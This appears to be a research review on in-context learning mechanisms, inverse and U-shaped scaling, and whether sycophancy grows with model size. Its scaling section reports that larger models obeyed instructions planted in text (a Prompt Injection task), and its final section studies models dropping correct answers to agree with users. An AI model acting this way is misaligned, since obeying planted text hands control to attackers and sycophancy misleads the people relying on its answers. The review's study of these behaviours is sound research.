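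The smallest model is weak evidence for the trend. It has only 48 heads, so its "top 2 per cent" is a single head, and its function-vector scores are very low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads properly. Across the twelve models, the scores do not rise steadily with size. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the strongest function-vector heads, perhaps because their heads use longer vectors than those in other models of similar size. The trend is therefore in how much damage ablation does, and differences in architecture may contribute to it.

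Removing a group of heads can also have little effect because strong effects within the group cancel out. Wang divided task-sensitive heads in Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters into those that support the right answer and those that suppress it. In one test of the 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups changed them very little. Wang did not test induction heads, but they may contain a similar mixture. If so, the small effect of removing them all would not show that each head has little effect.

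### Two measures of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their disagreement with the earlier work to the choice of metric rather than model size. Olsson and colleagues used the loss difference, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly used accuracy on few-shot tasks. When they also measured the loss difference, the ranking changed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads damaged the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The small-model explanation therefore holds up better when tested with the metric originally used to support it.

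Olsson and colleagues knew that "in-context learning" had both meanings. They chose the loss difference because it didn't depend on which tasks were selected, and noted that overall loss correlates on average with few-shot performance. That correlation turned out to be too weak to support conclusions about the mechanism.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link by training two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, they removed the training signal at every token that an induction head could have predicted (31.7 per cent of all tokens). After 5,000 training steps, this model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3 per cent of the time, against 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model. A third model, which lost the same number of training signals at random positions, scored 93.5 per cent. The drop in copying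 was therefore due to which tokens lost their training signal, rather than how many.

They then gave the first two models 34 tasks whose answers normally have to come from outside the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The model that was poor at copying scored 19.5 per cent on average, and the ordinary one 20.6. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues ruled that out, the poor copier scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model only 15.1, so some of the ordinary model's earlier score had come from copying.

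The loss difference gave very different results. It rose suddenly in the ordinary model and seemed to worsen during training in the other. But when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that neither model could predict by copying, the gap between the models disappeared. Ordinary text is so repetitive that the loss difference mostly measures how well a model copies.

The models are small and their scores are low. The main comparison uses only one training run of each kind, though a second comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The experiment is still especially useful because it weakens copying throughout training, whereas ablation removes heads only after the rest of the model has come to rely on them.

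### How the two kinds of head are related

Many function-vector heads seem to begin as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

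Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be an early version of the function-vector mechanism, which later replaces it because it works better. Or the heads may keep performing induction while also doing something else, which makes their attention more varied and lowers their induction scores. They think the second explanation fits less well, because removing function-vector heads that show little sign of induction still substantially harms in-context learning.

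Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still developed in the model that was poor at copying, and still mattered for its performance. Only one of that model's 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 80 per cent, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads therefore evidently don't need many strong induction heads in order to develop, but because some induction remained, the experiment doesn't rule out a small role for it.

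### Later tests and larger models

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the exclusion test on newly trained models. They compared three designs at 3 billion parameters: a standard model, one that began with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one that ran a single block of layers twice. In all three, as in Yin and Steinhardt's study, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the loss difference.

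However, the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the standard model did on both measures. All three apply the same number of layers to each token, and the grown model's final architecture is the same as the standard model's. The way a model acquires its layers can therefore shift the balance between the two mechanisms, even at the same size. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each type at each size, so some of the difference could be chance.

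Other studies still find that induction heads matter for few-shot tasks. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* covers models of 3 to 34 billion parameters and takes its main results from Llama3-8B. Removing the top 3 per cent of induction heads from that model greatly reduced accuracy, mainly because the model stopped answering with any of the labels in the prompt.

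This result does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt. The study does not report excluding heads that also carry function vectors, so it may have the same confound as Yin and Steinhardt's first round of ablations. In addition, its main tests are classification tasks, where every example ends in one of a few labels and copying is an easy way to find the labels. An exclusion test on the same tasks would help show which explanation is right.

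Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction by mixing short repeated sequences into some of the text used to train models of 130 million to 1 billion parameters. Induction activity increased, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple function tasks. Removing the top induction heads still hurt performance more than removing random heads, and the effect was largest in the models trained only on natural text. A high induction score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on induction.

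There is little evidence for models with more than 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt cite earlier studies, including one of a 66-billion-parameter model, in which removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, but they say this work did not control for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. In larger models, the balance between the two kinds of heads could keep shifting, level off, or matter less as other mechanisms contribute more.

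Researchers have already found some of those other mechanisms in models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, and finds heads, separate from the function-vector heads, that supply the "add one" step. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy a word's meaning instead of the word itself. In translation tasks, transferring the output of these heads from one prompt to another changes the answer's meaning, while transferring the output of function-vector heads can change its language. A study that compares only two kinds of head will miss these contributions or attribute them to whichever kind they most resemble.

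The models in these studies may also be a poor guide to newer ones of the same size. Eleven of Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models are from the Pythia and GPT-2 families. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models copied examples or followed definitions. Each prompt defined endings for invented words, one for size and one for number. The model then had to produce a combination that the prompt had not shown. It could copy the ending from the most similar example, which would be wrong, or build the right form from the definitions.

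Pythia-12B favored the copied answer, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, favored the right one. Yang and colleagues conclude that size does not explain the grouping. They also followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining and found that, somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, its answers came to depend more on the question than on the nearest example, even though its number of parameters stayed the same. On this test, a small recent model may be a better stand-in for a large recent one than a larger model from an older family.

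## Why do models get worse at some tasks as they grow, and then better?

Larger models do better on most tests, but on some tasks they do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On several of these tasks, performance improved again in still larger models, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Someone who tests only small and medium-sized models can therefore wrongly conclude that performance keeps falling as models grow.

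### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to collect tasks on which larger models do worse, which they describe in *Inverse Scaling*. Each entrant submitted at least 300 examples of a task and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on it. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case an entrant had found a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize, partly because many of the tasks did not convincingly show that failure would matter in the real world.

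An easy task will show inverse scaling if its answer key is wrong, because larger models give more correct answers, which the key marks as errors. To check for this, the organisers had crowdworkers answer a sample from each winning task, and the crowdworkers' answers matched the key 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. The first is a strong prior, as in the Memo Trap task. One prompt asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and supplies the words "Absence makes the heart grow". Given a choice between "heavy" and "fonder", larger models more often pick "fonder". Most model families got steadily worse at this task, and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model.

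The second cause is unwanted imitation, which applies to only one of the winning tasks, Modus Tollens. A typical question says that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John has no dog, then asks whether it follows that he has no pet. It does, but people often get such questions wrong, and a model trained on their writing may learn the mistake. In most model families, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero as the models grew. However, the right answer to every question in the set is "Yes", so the models may only have switched from answering "Yes" by default to answering "No" by default.

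A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions, so a model has to say whether a beagle is not a dog or not a pigeon. Small models answer at random, while larger ones associate beagles with dogs and choose "dog", which answers the easier question without the "not".

The last cause is misleading examples. In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten bets, each with a correct verdict on whether taking it was a good decision. In all ten, the good bets win and the bad bets lose. The final question describes a bad bet that won or a good one that lost. A model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes gets it wrong. In every model family, accuracy started near chance and fell below it at around $10^{22}$ FLOP.

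McKenzie and colleagues inferred these hypothetical causes from the tasks and the models' outputs, and no one observed the mechanisms inside a model. In Pattern Match Suppression, another winner, a model must break a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A by writing A again instead of B. They connect this task with induction heads, which would tend to continue the pattern. Disabling those heads would test the idea, but the study reports no such ablation.

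The four categories also did not separate the tasks that models got worse at from the others when *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) ran ten of the tasks. It tested Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points during training.

### What happened in a larger model

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same prompts on four PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. They classed only four of the eleven tasks as still inverse and six as U-shaped. Scores on the remaining task rose with every increase in size. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives loss (lower is better).

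| Task | What a right answer requires | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Wei and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Using a new definition, such as π = 462 | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Choosing the fact that adds something new | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Breaking a repeated pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
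| Prompt Injection (loss) | Ignoring an instruction planted in the text | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| NeQA | Answering a negated question | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Changing the end of a famous phrase | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Accepting a valid deduction | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Rounding to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
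| Hindsight Neglect | Judging a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | Repeating a sentence with its mistake | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solving a sum after examples with repeated answers | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

The labels "inverse" and "U-shaped" make the results look more consistent than they are. Of the four inverse tasks, only Redefine has scores that fall with every increase in scale, and on Prompt Injection the largest model does better than the next largest. Of the six U-shaped tasks, only Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect end with higher scores than they began with, so a score that has started to rise has not necessarily recovered. McKenzie and colleagues make the same objection about Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA.

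The first step in each row is also harder to interpret, because the smallest PaLM model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. A fall between 1 and 8 billion parameters could come from the extra data as well as the extra size. The last step, where most of the rises occur, compares models trained on the same number of tokens.

The winning tasks were chosen because larger models did worse on them, and chance probably exaggerated those declines a little, so one would expect a weaker decline in a new family of models. That does not explain why accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell to 20 per cent and then climbed to 88.3 per cent. GPT-4 also did well on Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but its size isn't public, so its results can't be placed on a curve of accuracy against size.

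Models can also get better at a task as they grow, and then worse. Across the contest's model families, loss on Prompt Injection fell up to about $10^{21}$ FLOP and then rose. Small models could not do the basic task of repeating or capitalising a sentence. Somewhat larger models could, but still larger ones began to obey instructions planted inside the sentence, perhaps because they had become better at following instructions in general.

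Inverse scaling can also occur when a model of fixed size is trained on more data. Michaelov and Bergen found that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got worse during training on eight of twelve tasks (the ten from the contest and two versions of a test of common misconceptions). On five of the eight, the decline was steeper in larger models. A developer who measures a behaviour halfway through training may therefore get a different result at the end.

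### How two improving skills can lower a score

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a true task and a distractor task. Small models can perform neither, so they guess. Medium-sized models can perform the distractor task, which gives them wrong answers. Large models can ignore the distractor and perform the true task. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it, but a short calculation shows that it could produce a U shape.

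Take negated questions with two options. Suppose a model knows the underlying fact with probability $k$ and notices the "not" with probability $n$, and that the two are independent. If it notices the "not", it is right when it knows the fact. If it misses the "not", it is right only when it has the fact wrong. Its accuracy is therefore

$$nk + (1-n)(1-k).$$

Three imaginary models give the following results:

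| Model | Knows the fact ($k$) | Notices "not" ($n$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% |

Both skills improve at every step, yet the score falls by 32 points and then rises by 68. Rewriting the formula shows why:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + 2\left(k-\tfrac12\right)\left(n-\tfrac12\right).$$

Learning more facts lowers a model's score until the model notices the "not" more than half the time, and raises it from then on. A researcher who had tested only the small and medium models would expect the score to keep falling, to below 18 per cent for the large model, when it actually rises.

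Asking the same questions without the "not" would have helped predict the turn, whereas more data points below it would not have helped much. The score on those questions gives an estimate of $k$, and the two scores together give $n$. If $n$ is rising, the score with the "not" is likely to turn. For example, if PaLM's two largest models both answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly without the "not", their NeQA scores of 29 and 40 per cent would mean that they took the "not" into account about 24 and 38 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent is my assumption, since Wei and colleagues did not measure it. They caution that the true task and the distractor could interact, so testing the distractor separately might give only a rough answer.

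Prompting experiments provide some indirect support for the distractor account. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the largest PaLM model scored 61.7 per cent on NeQA, and 89 per cent when the example included step-by-step reasoning. The model could evidently handle negation, but often failed to with the plain prompt. On Modus Tollens, step-by-step reasoning brought all four models above 99 per cent, including the 8-billion-parameter model that had scored zero.

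### Do larger models hold on to what they know, or override it?

The strong-prior tasks suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. The flipped-label tests in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), where every solved example has the opposite of its usual label, suggest that larger models are better at setting prior knowledge aside. These conclusions can't both be true of large models in general.

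Differences between model families cannot fully explain the conflict, because larger PaLM models followed flipped labels more closely but were less accurate on Redefine. Family does affect results on individual tasks. Among the Pythia models that Michaelov and Bergen tested, larger ones were better at Resisting Correction, whereas larger models in the contest tended to be worse.

In Memo Trap, part of the conflict may come from misreading the small models' scores. The smallest PaLM model scored 54.6 per cent, which is not much better than guessing between two endings. Perhaps it wasn't following the instruction at all and simply didn't know the quotation well. Suppose a model obeys the instruction with probability $n$, and otherwise picks the familiar ending with probability $k$. Its accuracy is then

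$$n + (1-n)(1-k).$$

A small model with $n = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$ scores 55 per cent. A larger one with $n = 0.3$ and $k = 0.95$ scores 33.5 per cent, although it follows the instruction three times as often. I chose these values to give scores close to PaLM's first two, and other values would fit equally well. The example shows that a falling score doesn't have to mean that a model follows the prompt less often.

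This can't explain the results on Redefine or Resisting Correction. The smallest PaLM model scored 71.5 per cent on Redefine and 92.6 per cent on Resisting Correction, so it was doing something right, even if that was only copying from the prompt.

Better evidence supports the number of examples as an explanation. The flipped-label prompts contained 32 examples for each two-class task, whereas the Memo Trap and Redefine prompts gave an instruction but no examples. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to Redefine, the largest PaLM model's accuracy rose from 44.1 to 69.1 per cent, and accuracy no longer fell as models grew. On Memo Trap, one example raised the same model's accuracy from 40.2 to 57.8 per cent.

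The content of the examples also seems to matter. Resisting Correction already includes two examples of repeating a sentence, but neither sentence contains a mistake, so the examples don't show whether to copy mistakes or correct them. Every flipped label, by contrast, contradicts the model's prior. When Wei and colleagues first gave the largest model a complete solved case whose sentence did contain a mistake, its score rose from 82.7 to 98.4 per cent.

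McKenzie and colleagues found that examples in the prompt helped Gopher models of every size on Redefine, and Anthropic's models of every size on Memo Trap, but performance still declined as the models grew, over at least part of the size range.

How strongly a model has memorised the text may matter too, though the evidence is indirect. A famous quotation appears word for word in many documents, and McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which models ten times larger memorised roughly 19 per cent more of their training data. By contrast, even small models already link praise with the word "positive". Growth could therefore make a model much more likely to complete a quotation from memory while hardly changing its tendency to label praise "positive". The Pythia results fit this fairly well. As those models grew, they got worse at Memo Trap, better at Resisting Correction, and neither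 better nor worse at Redefine. None of these studies varied how often a phrase appears in the training data while keeping the task the same, which would test this explanation more directly.

Post-training does not resolve the conflict, because it seems to shift results on both kinds of test in the same direction, possibly by making models rely more on their priors. In the contest, the decline on Resisting Correction was steeper in two model families that had been fine-tuned on human judgements of their outputs. In the flipped-label tests, Flan-PaLM followed the examples less than PaLM did. PaLM also shows both sides of the conflict without post-training.

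I think the most likely explanation is that larger models have stronger priors on some material and are also better at learning from examples. Which effect is stronger depends on how clearly the prompt shows that the prior is wrong. Giving the model 32 examples that contradict the prior is often enough to override it, whereas a single instruction often isn't.

### Smaller models that beat larger ones in 2026

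The contest tasks were designed to make models give wrong answers. Two recent studies found examples of the same effect in ordinary benchmarks, but in both, the examples were chosen after the results were known.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems. On 115 of the problems (7.7 per cent), small models beat large ones by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim attributes this to large models writing long answers and introducing mistakes as they do so. When seven of the models had to answer those 115 problems briefly, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 per cent, and the small models' lead shrank from 44.2 to 14.8 points. On the mathematics and science-knowledge benchmarks, the large models overtook the small ones.

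Hakim tested the brief prompt only on problems chosen because large models had failed them. Rewording a prompt often changes a model's answers, and if most of them were wrong to begin with, the changes will tend to be improvements, whatever the new wording is. A prompt asking for the answer without reasoning also raised the large models' accuracy, to 61.7 per cent. A fairer test would include the other 1,370 problems, or choose the problems using some models and test the brief prompt on others.

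The brief prompts also changed the format of the answers. For most multiple-choice questions, the standard prompt did not say how to answer, and the scoring program marked a response wrong if it could not find a clear choice. The brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation, so some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to score. The results on BoolQ, a reading benchmark, support this explanation. It was the only benchmark whose standard prompt already specified the form of the answer, and the only one where the brief prompt did not narrow the gap.

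The comparison between model sizes is also weak, because Hakim counts eleven models with at least 70 billion parameters but the paper lists only four, all of them Llamas. Verbosity could still cause large models to fail, but this study doesn't establish how often it does.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared smaller vision-language models with larger ones from the same family, using 19 models from four families. A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the two models shared at least 20 questions of one type and the smaller model got at least five more of them right. Of the 10,434 comparisons, 375 (3.6 per cent) met these criteria, while the larger model was ahead in about three quarters of all comparisons.

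Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that with so many comparisons, some small models will win by chance. After they corrected for all 10,434 comparisons, only 16 of the 375 cases remained statistically significant. The five-question threshold is also low. When they reran six of the strongest cases on different hardware, the smaller model's lead changed by as many as 11 questions, though it never disappeared. Better evidence is that 13 types of question showed the effect in at least three of the four families, especially puzzles that require comparing several images.

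It is also not always clear which model counts as larger. In the strongest case, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 84 per cent on jigsaw puzzles and a 30-billion-parameter version scored 60, but the 30-billion-parameter version uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. When Saxena and colleagues kept only pairs in which the larger model used at least twice as many parameters per token, 239 cases remained.

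They then asked both models in each pair to reason step by step. The smaller model kept a lead of at least five questions in 96 of the 375 cases, and the larger model took a lead of that size in 101. Some of this change is expected when retesting cases chosen for their gaps, and the smaller models did lose accuracy in 251 of them. The effect persisted in 42 per cent of cases on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, but in only 8 per cent on the main test set of university-level questions. Reasoning may help less when a model has misread the image.

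Hakim's remedy had large models write less, while this one had them write more. Both seemed to work, which is a reason to be cautious about any remedy tested only on questions that large models had already got wrong.

In most of the vision-language cases, performance dips at intermediate model sizes and then recovers, while few cases show a steady decline. When Saxena and colleagues compared the smallest model in each family with the largest, the smallest led by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons, excluding Molmo 2, which has only two sizes.

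## Does sycophancy grow with model size, and has it one cause?

Sycophancy means making an answer less accurate by shifting it towards what the user says or seems to want. Early studies found more of it in larger models, and some papers from 2026 still describe it as getting worse with size. On factual questions, however, recent studies have mostly found that larger post-trained models are less likely to abandon correct answers. The term also covers at least two behaviours that seem to arise at different stages of training.

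### Agreeing with a user's opinions

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM versions. Each prompt revealed a user's views and then asked for the model's opinion on a question with no correct answer. The questions came from a survey of language-processing researchers, a survey of philosophers and a political quiz. A sycophantic model picks the option that matches the user's view.

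Agreement with the user rose by 19.8 per cent from the 8- to the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, and by another 10.0 per cent from there to the 540-billion-parameter model. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0 per cent in the smallest model, more than either increase in size did. When the researchers removed the user's view from the prompt, the models showed no preference for the options that would have matched it.

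Some other model families did not follow this pattern. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a 2022 study found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. A later rerun of one of that study's tests found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models at any size. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

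Wei and colleagues saw no obvious reason for larger models to be more sycophantic. In a footnote, they suggest that larger models may simply be better at spotting which option matches the user's view. A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are two options, and a model works out which one the user favours with probability $m$. If it does, it picks that option with probability $s$, and otherwise it guesses. It then agrees with the user at a rate of

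$$ms + \tfrac12(1-m).$$

In a hypothetical case where $s$ is 0.9 for both a small and a large model, but $m$ is 0.2 for the small one and 0.9 for the large one, they agree with the user 58 and 86 per cent of the time. Agreement can therefore rise steeply even if both models are equally likely to side with a view they have recognised. Asking each model which option the user would choose would give an estimate of $m$, and so separate the two explanations.

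In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-3.5 followed a wrong hint on none of 100 hard mathematics problems, while the far more capable GPT-5.1 followed it on 8. GPT-3.5 did follow hints on an easier set, 24 to 32 per cent of the time. The paper's explanation is that a model needs some skill to invent a plausible route from its own working to the wrong answer. The comparison supports the idea that sycophancy can require competence, but the two models differ in much more than size, so it does not show how much of any size trend this requirement explains.

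### Holding on to facts

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 instruction-tuned models on about 42,000 factual questions, each with a single short answer. It asked each question alone, then with a correct suggestion from the user, then with an incorrect one, phrasing the suggestions in 21 ways. Its sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

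Larger models abandoned correct answers less often. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, after which the trend flattened. When a model's first answer was wrong and the user suggested another wrong answer, larger models were no better at correcting themselves. In most model families, however, they accepted a correct suggestion more often, so they were not simply less likely to change their answers. Greater knowledge could explain both results, since it would make a model more likely to keep a correct answer and to accept one from the user.

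Results by question difficulty also suggest that sycophancy depends on what a model knows. Models gave up 47.2 per cent of their initially correct answers on the hardest science and technology questions, compared with 10.9 per cent on the easiest.

Opinion questions have no correct answer that would give a model grounds to disagree with the user. As a model grows, it may therefore become better at recognising the user's view without gaining any stronger reason to contradict it. On factual questions, a larger model also has more knowledge that can count against the user's claim. Sycophancy could therefore rise with model size on opinion questions and fall on factual ones.

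However, a model can agree with a user even when it knows the user is wrong. Wei and colleagues also gave Flan-PaLM models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, every model except the smallest rejected the sums nearly 100 per cent of the time. When the prompt introduced a user who agreed with the false sum, models of all sizes tended to agree too. They suggest that instruction tuning may have failed to teach the models the difference between an opinion and an instruction.

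They then fine-tuned the models on claims whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion. This restored near-perfect accuracy on the sums in all but the smallest model, which began to agree with every false statement. The same post-training can therefore help a large model and harm a small one, which would create a size trend that the base models did not have. Model families also differ at similar sizes. In *SyPS* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least sensitive to social cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely.

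### The gap and the push

A model changes its answer when the user's influence outweighs its original preference. A count of changed answers mixes these two quantities, so Yao and colleagues measure them separately. The gap is the lead, in log-odds, of the model's own answer over the one the user suggests:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p(\text{model's answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}.$$

The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead:

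$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}.$$

With two options, the answer flips when the push is larger than the original gap. Take two models that both start with the correct answer, and a suggestion that pushes each of them by exactly 1.0:

| Probability of the correct answer before | Gap before | Gap after | Probability after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.20 | 77% | Keeps its answer |
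| 60% | 0.41 | −0.59 | 36% | Flips |

The first model looks less sycophantic, but the suggestion moved both by the same amount. The first simply held its answer more firmly.

Post-training can make a model firmer in its answers without making it much more accurate. Yao and colleagues found that it multiplied the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by about 2 to 20, while accuracy on three of their four datasets changed by only a few percentage points. The post-trained models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 89 per cent, well above their actual accuracy. A larger lead makes a model less likely to abandon a right answer after bad advice, but also less likely to abandon a wrong one when corrected.

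De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, made a similar separation in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They asked each model factual questions with two options and kept only those it answered correctly without pressure. The pressure included users who expressed different degrees of certainty, experts who endorsed the wrong answer, and offers of money for giving it. The table compares the smallest and largest models within each family, with median changes in log-odds.

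| Type of model | Change in gap | Change in push | Answers changed under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +2.88 | +0.85 | Little change with size |
| Instruction-tuned | +7.68 | −1.44 | Fewer in larger models |

Larger base models favoured the truth more strongly but also tended to shift further under pressure. These effects partly offset each other, so the share of changed answers hid much of the difference between model sizes. The median shift for base models also hides variation between questions, since the shift grew with model size on some and shrank on others. Among the instruction-tuned models, the larger model favoured the truth more strongly and shifted less under pressure.

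De Marez and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned models of the same size. The instruction-tuned version resisted sycophancy better in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. A developer who tested only small models might conclude that instruction tuning does little for factual sycophancy, or makes it worse.

Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but they also ran a smaller comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion, using the academic questions in the MMLU benchmark. Size added little to the gap in base models. In one prompt format, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model had a typical lead of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model. The push did not shrink with size, and among the Qwen2.5 Instruct models it was largest at 32 and 72 billion parameters.

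The two studies may agree on the gap in base models if most of its growth happens below 7 billion parameters, since only De Marez and colleagues tested models that small. They disagree more clearly about the push in instruction-tuned models. The studies used different questions, model families and kinds of pressure, and neither shows which of these differences matters.

Log-odds are also hard to compare across models. If training tripled all of a model's log-odds, its gap and push would both triple and the same answers would flip. A larger push in raw log-odds therefore does not by itself show that a model gives more weight to the user. To account for this, De Marez and colleagues also divided each model's push by the spread of its gaps. On that scale, they could not detect a difference in sensitivity between base and instruction-tuned models overall.

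### Two behaviours with different origins

In their main comparison, Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each lineage includes a base model and at least one post-trained version, and Tülu 3's base model is Llama 3.1. For OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, they also tested intermediate versions, saved after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and after further training on preferred answers.

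In the first test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" appeared before a multiple-choice question. Other versions attributed the claim to a professor, a stranger or a stranger who was nearly always wrong. All the base models already moved towards the suggested answer, and the relative influence of the different suggestions was similar in the released models. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor had more influence than the unreliable stranger, across four datasets and five pairs of base and released models. The base and released models showed the same direction of difference in 196 of the 200 cases.

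Much of the effect did not require deference, however. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. In base models, a professor's or user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of this bare mention. Post-training raised that addition to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in Llama 3.1.

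In the second test, the model answered a question and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues grouped the questions into fifths by how firmly each model held its answer. Base models abandoned no more than 20 per cent of their correct answers in nearly every group, and almost none in the most firmly held group. Released models abandoned more than half in the least firmly held group and between 6 and 52 per cent in the most firmly held. The tendency to give in to unsupported objections therefore seems to arise mainly in post-training.

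This test worked on only three of the four base models, because OLMo-2 stopped answering with a letter. Base models may also keep their answers partly because they don't recognise the second message as an objection from someone they are talking to, which would be another competence explanation. This can't fully explain the result for Llama 3.1, whose base model switched its answer on about half the questions when the user replied with a specific wrong answer.

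Suggesting a specific alternative had an even stronger effect on post-trained models. They adopted it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2 changed all its firmest answers at every stage of post-training, but Qwen2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers. Post-training therefore does not necessarily make a model change its answers regardless of how firm they are.

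These results complicate the common explanation that models become sycophantic by learning to please human judges. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training a model to earn a higher reward increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among its high-reward answers. Preference training could therefore amplify sycophancy, but Yao and colleagues found it already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo-2.

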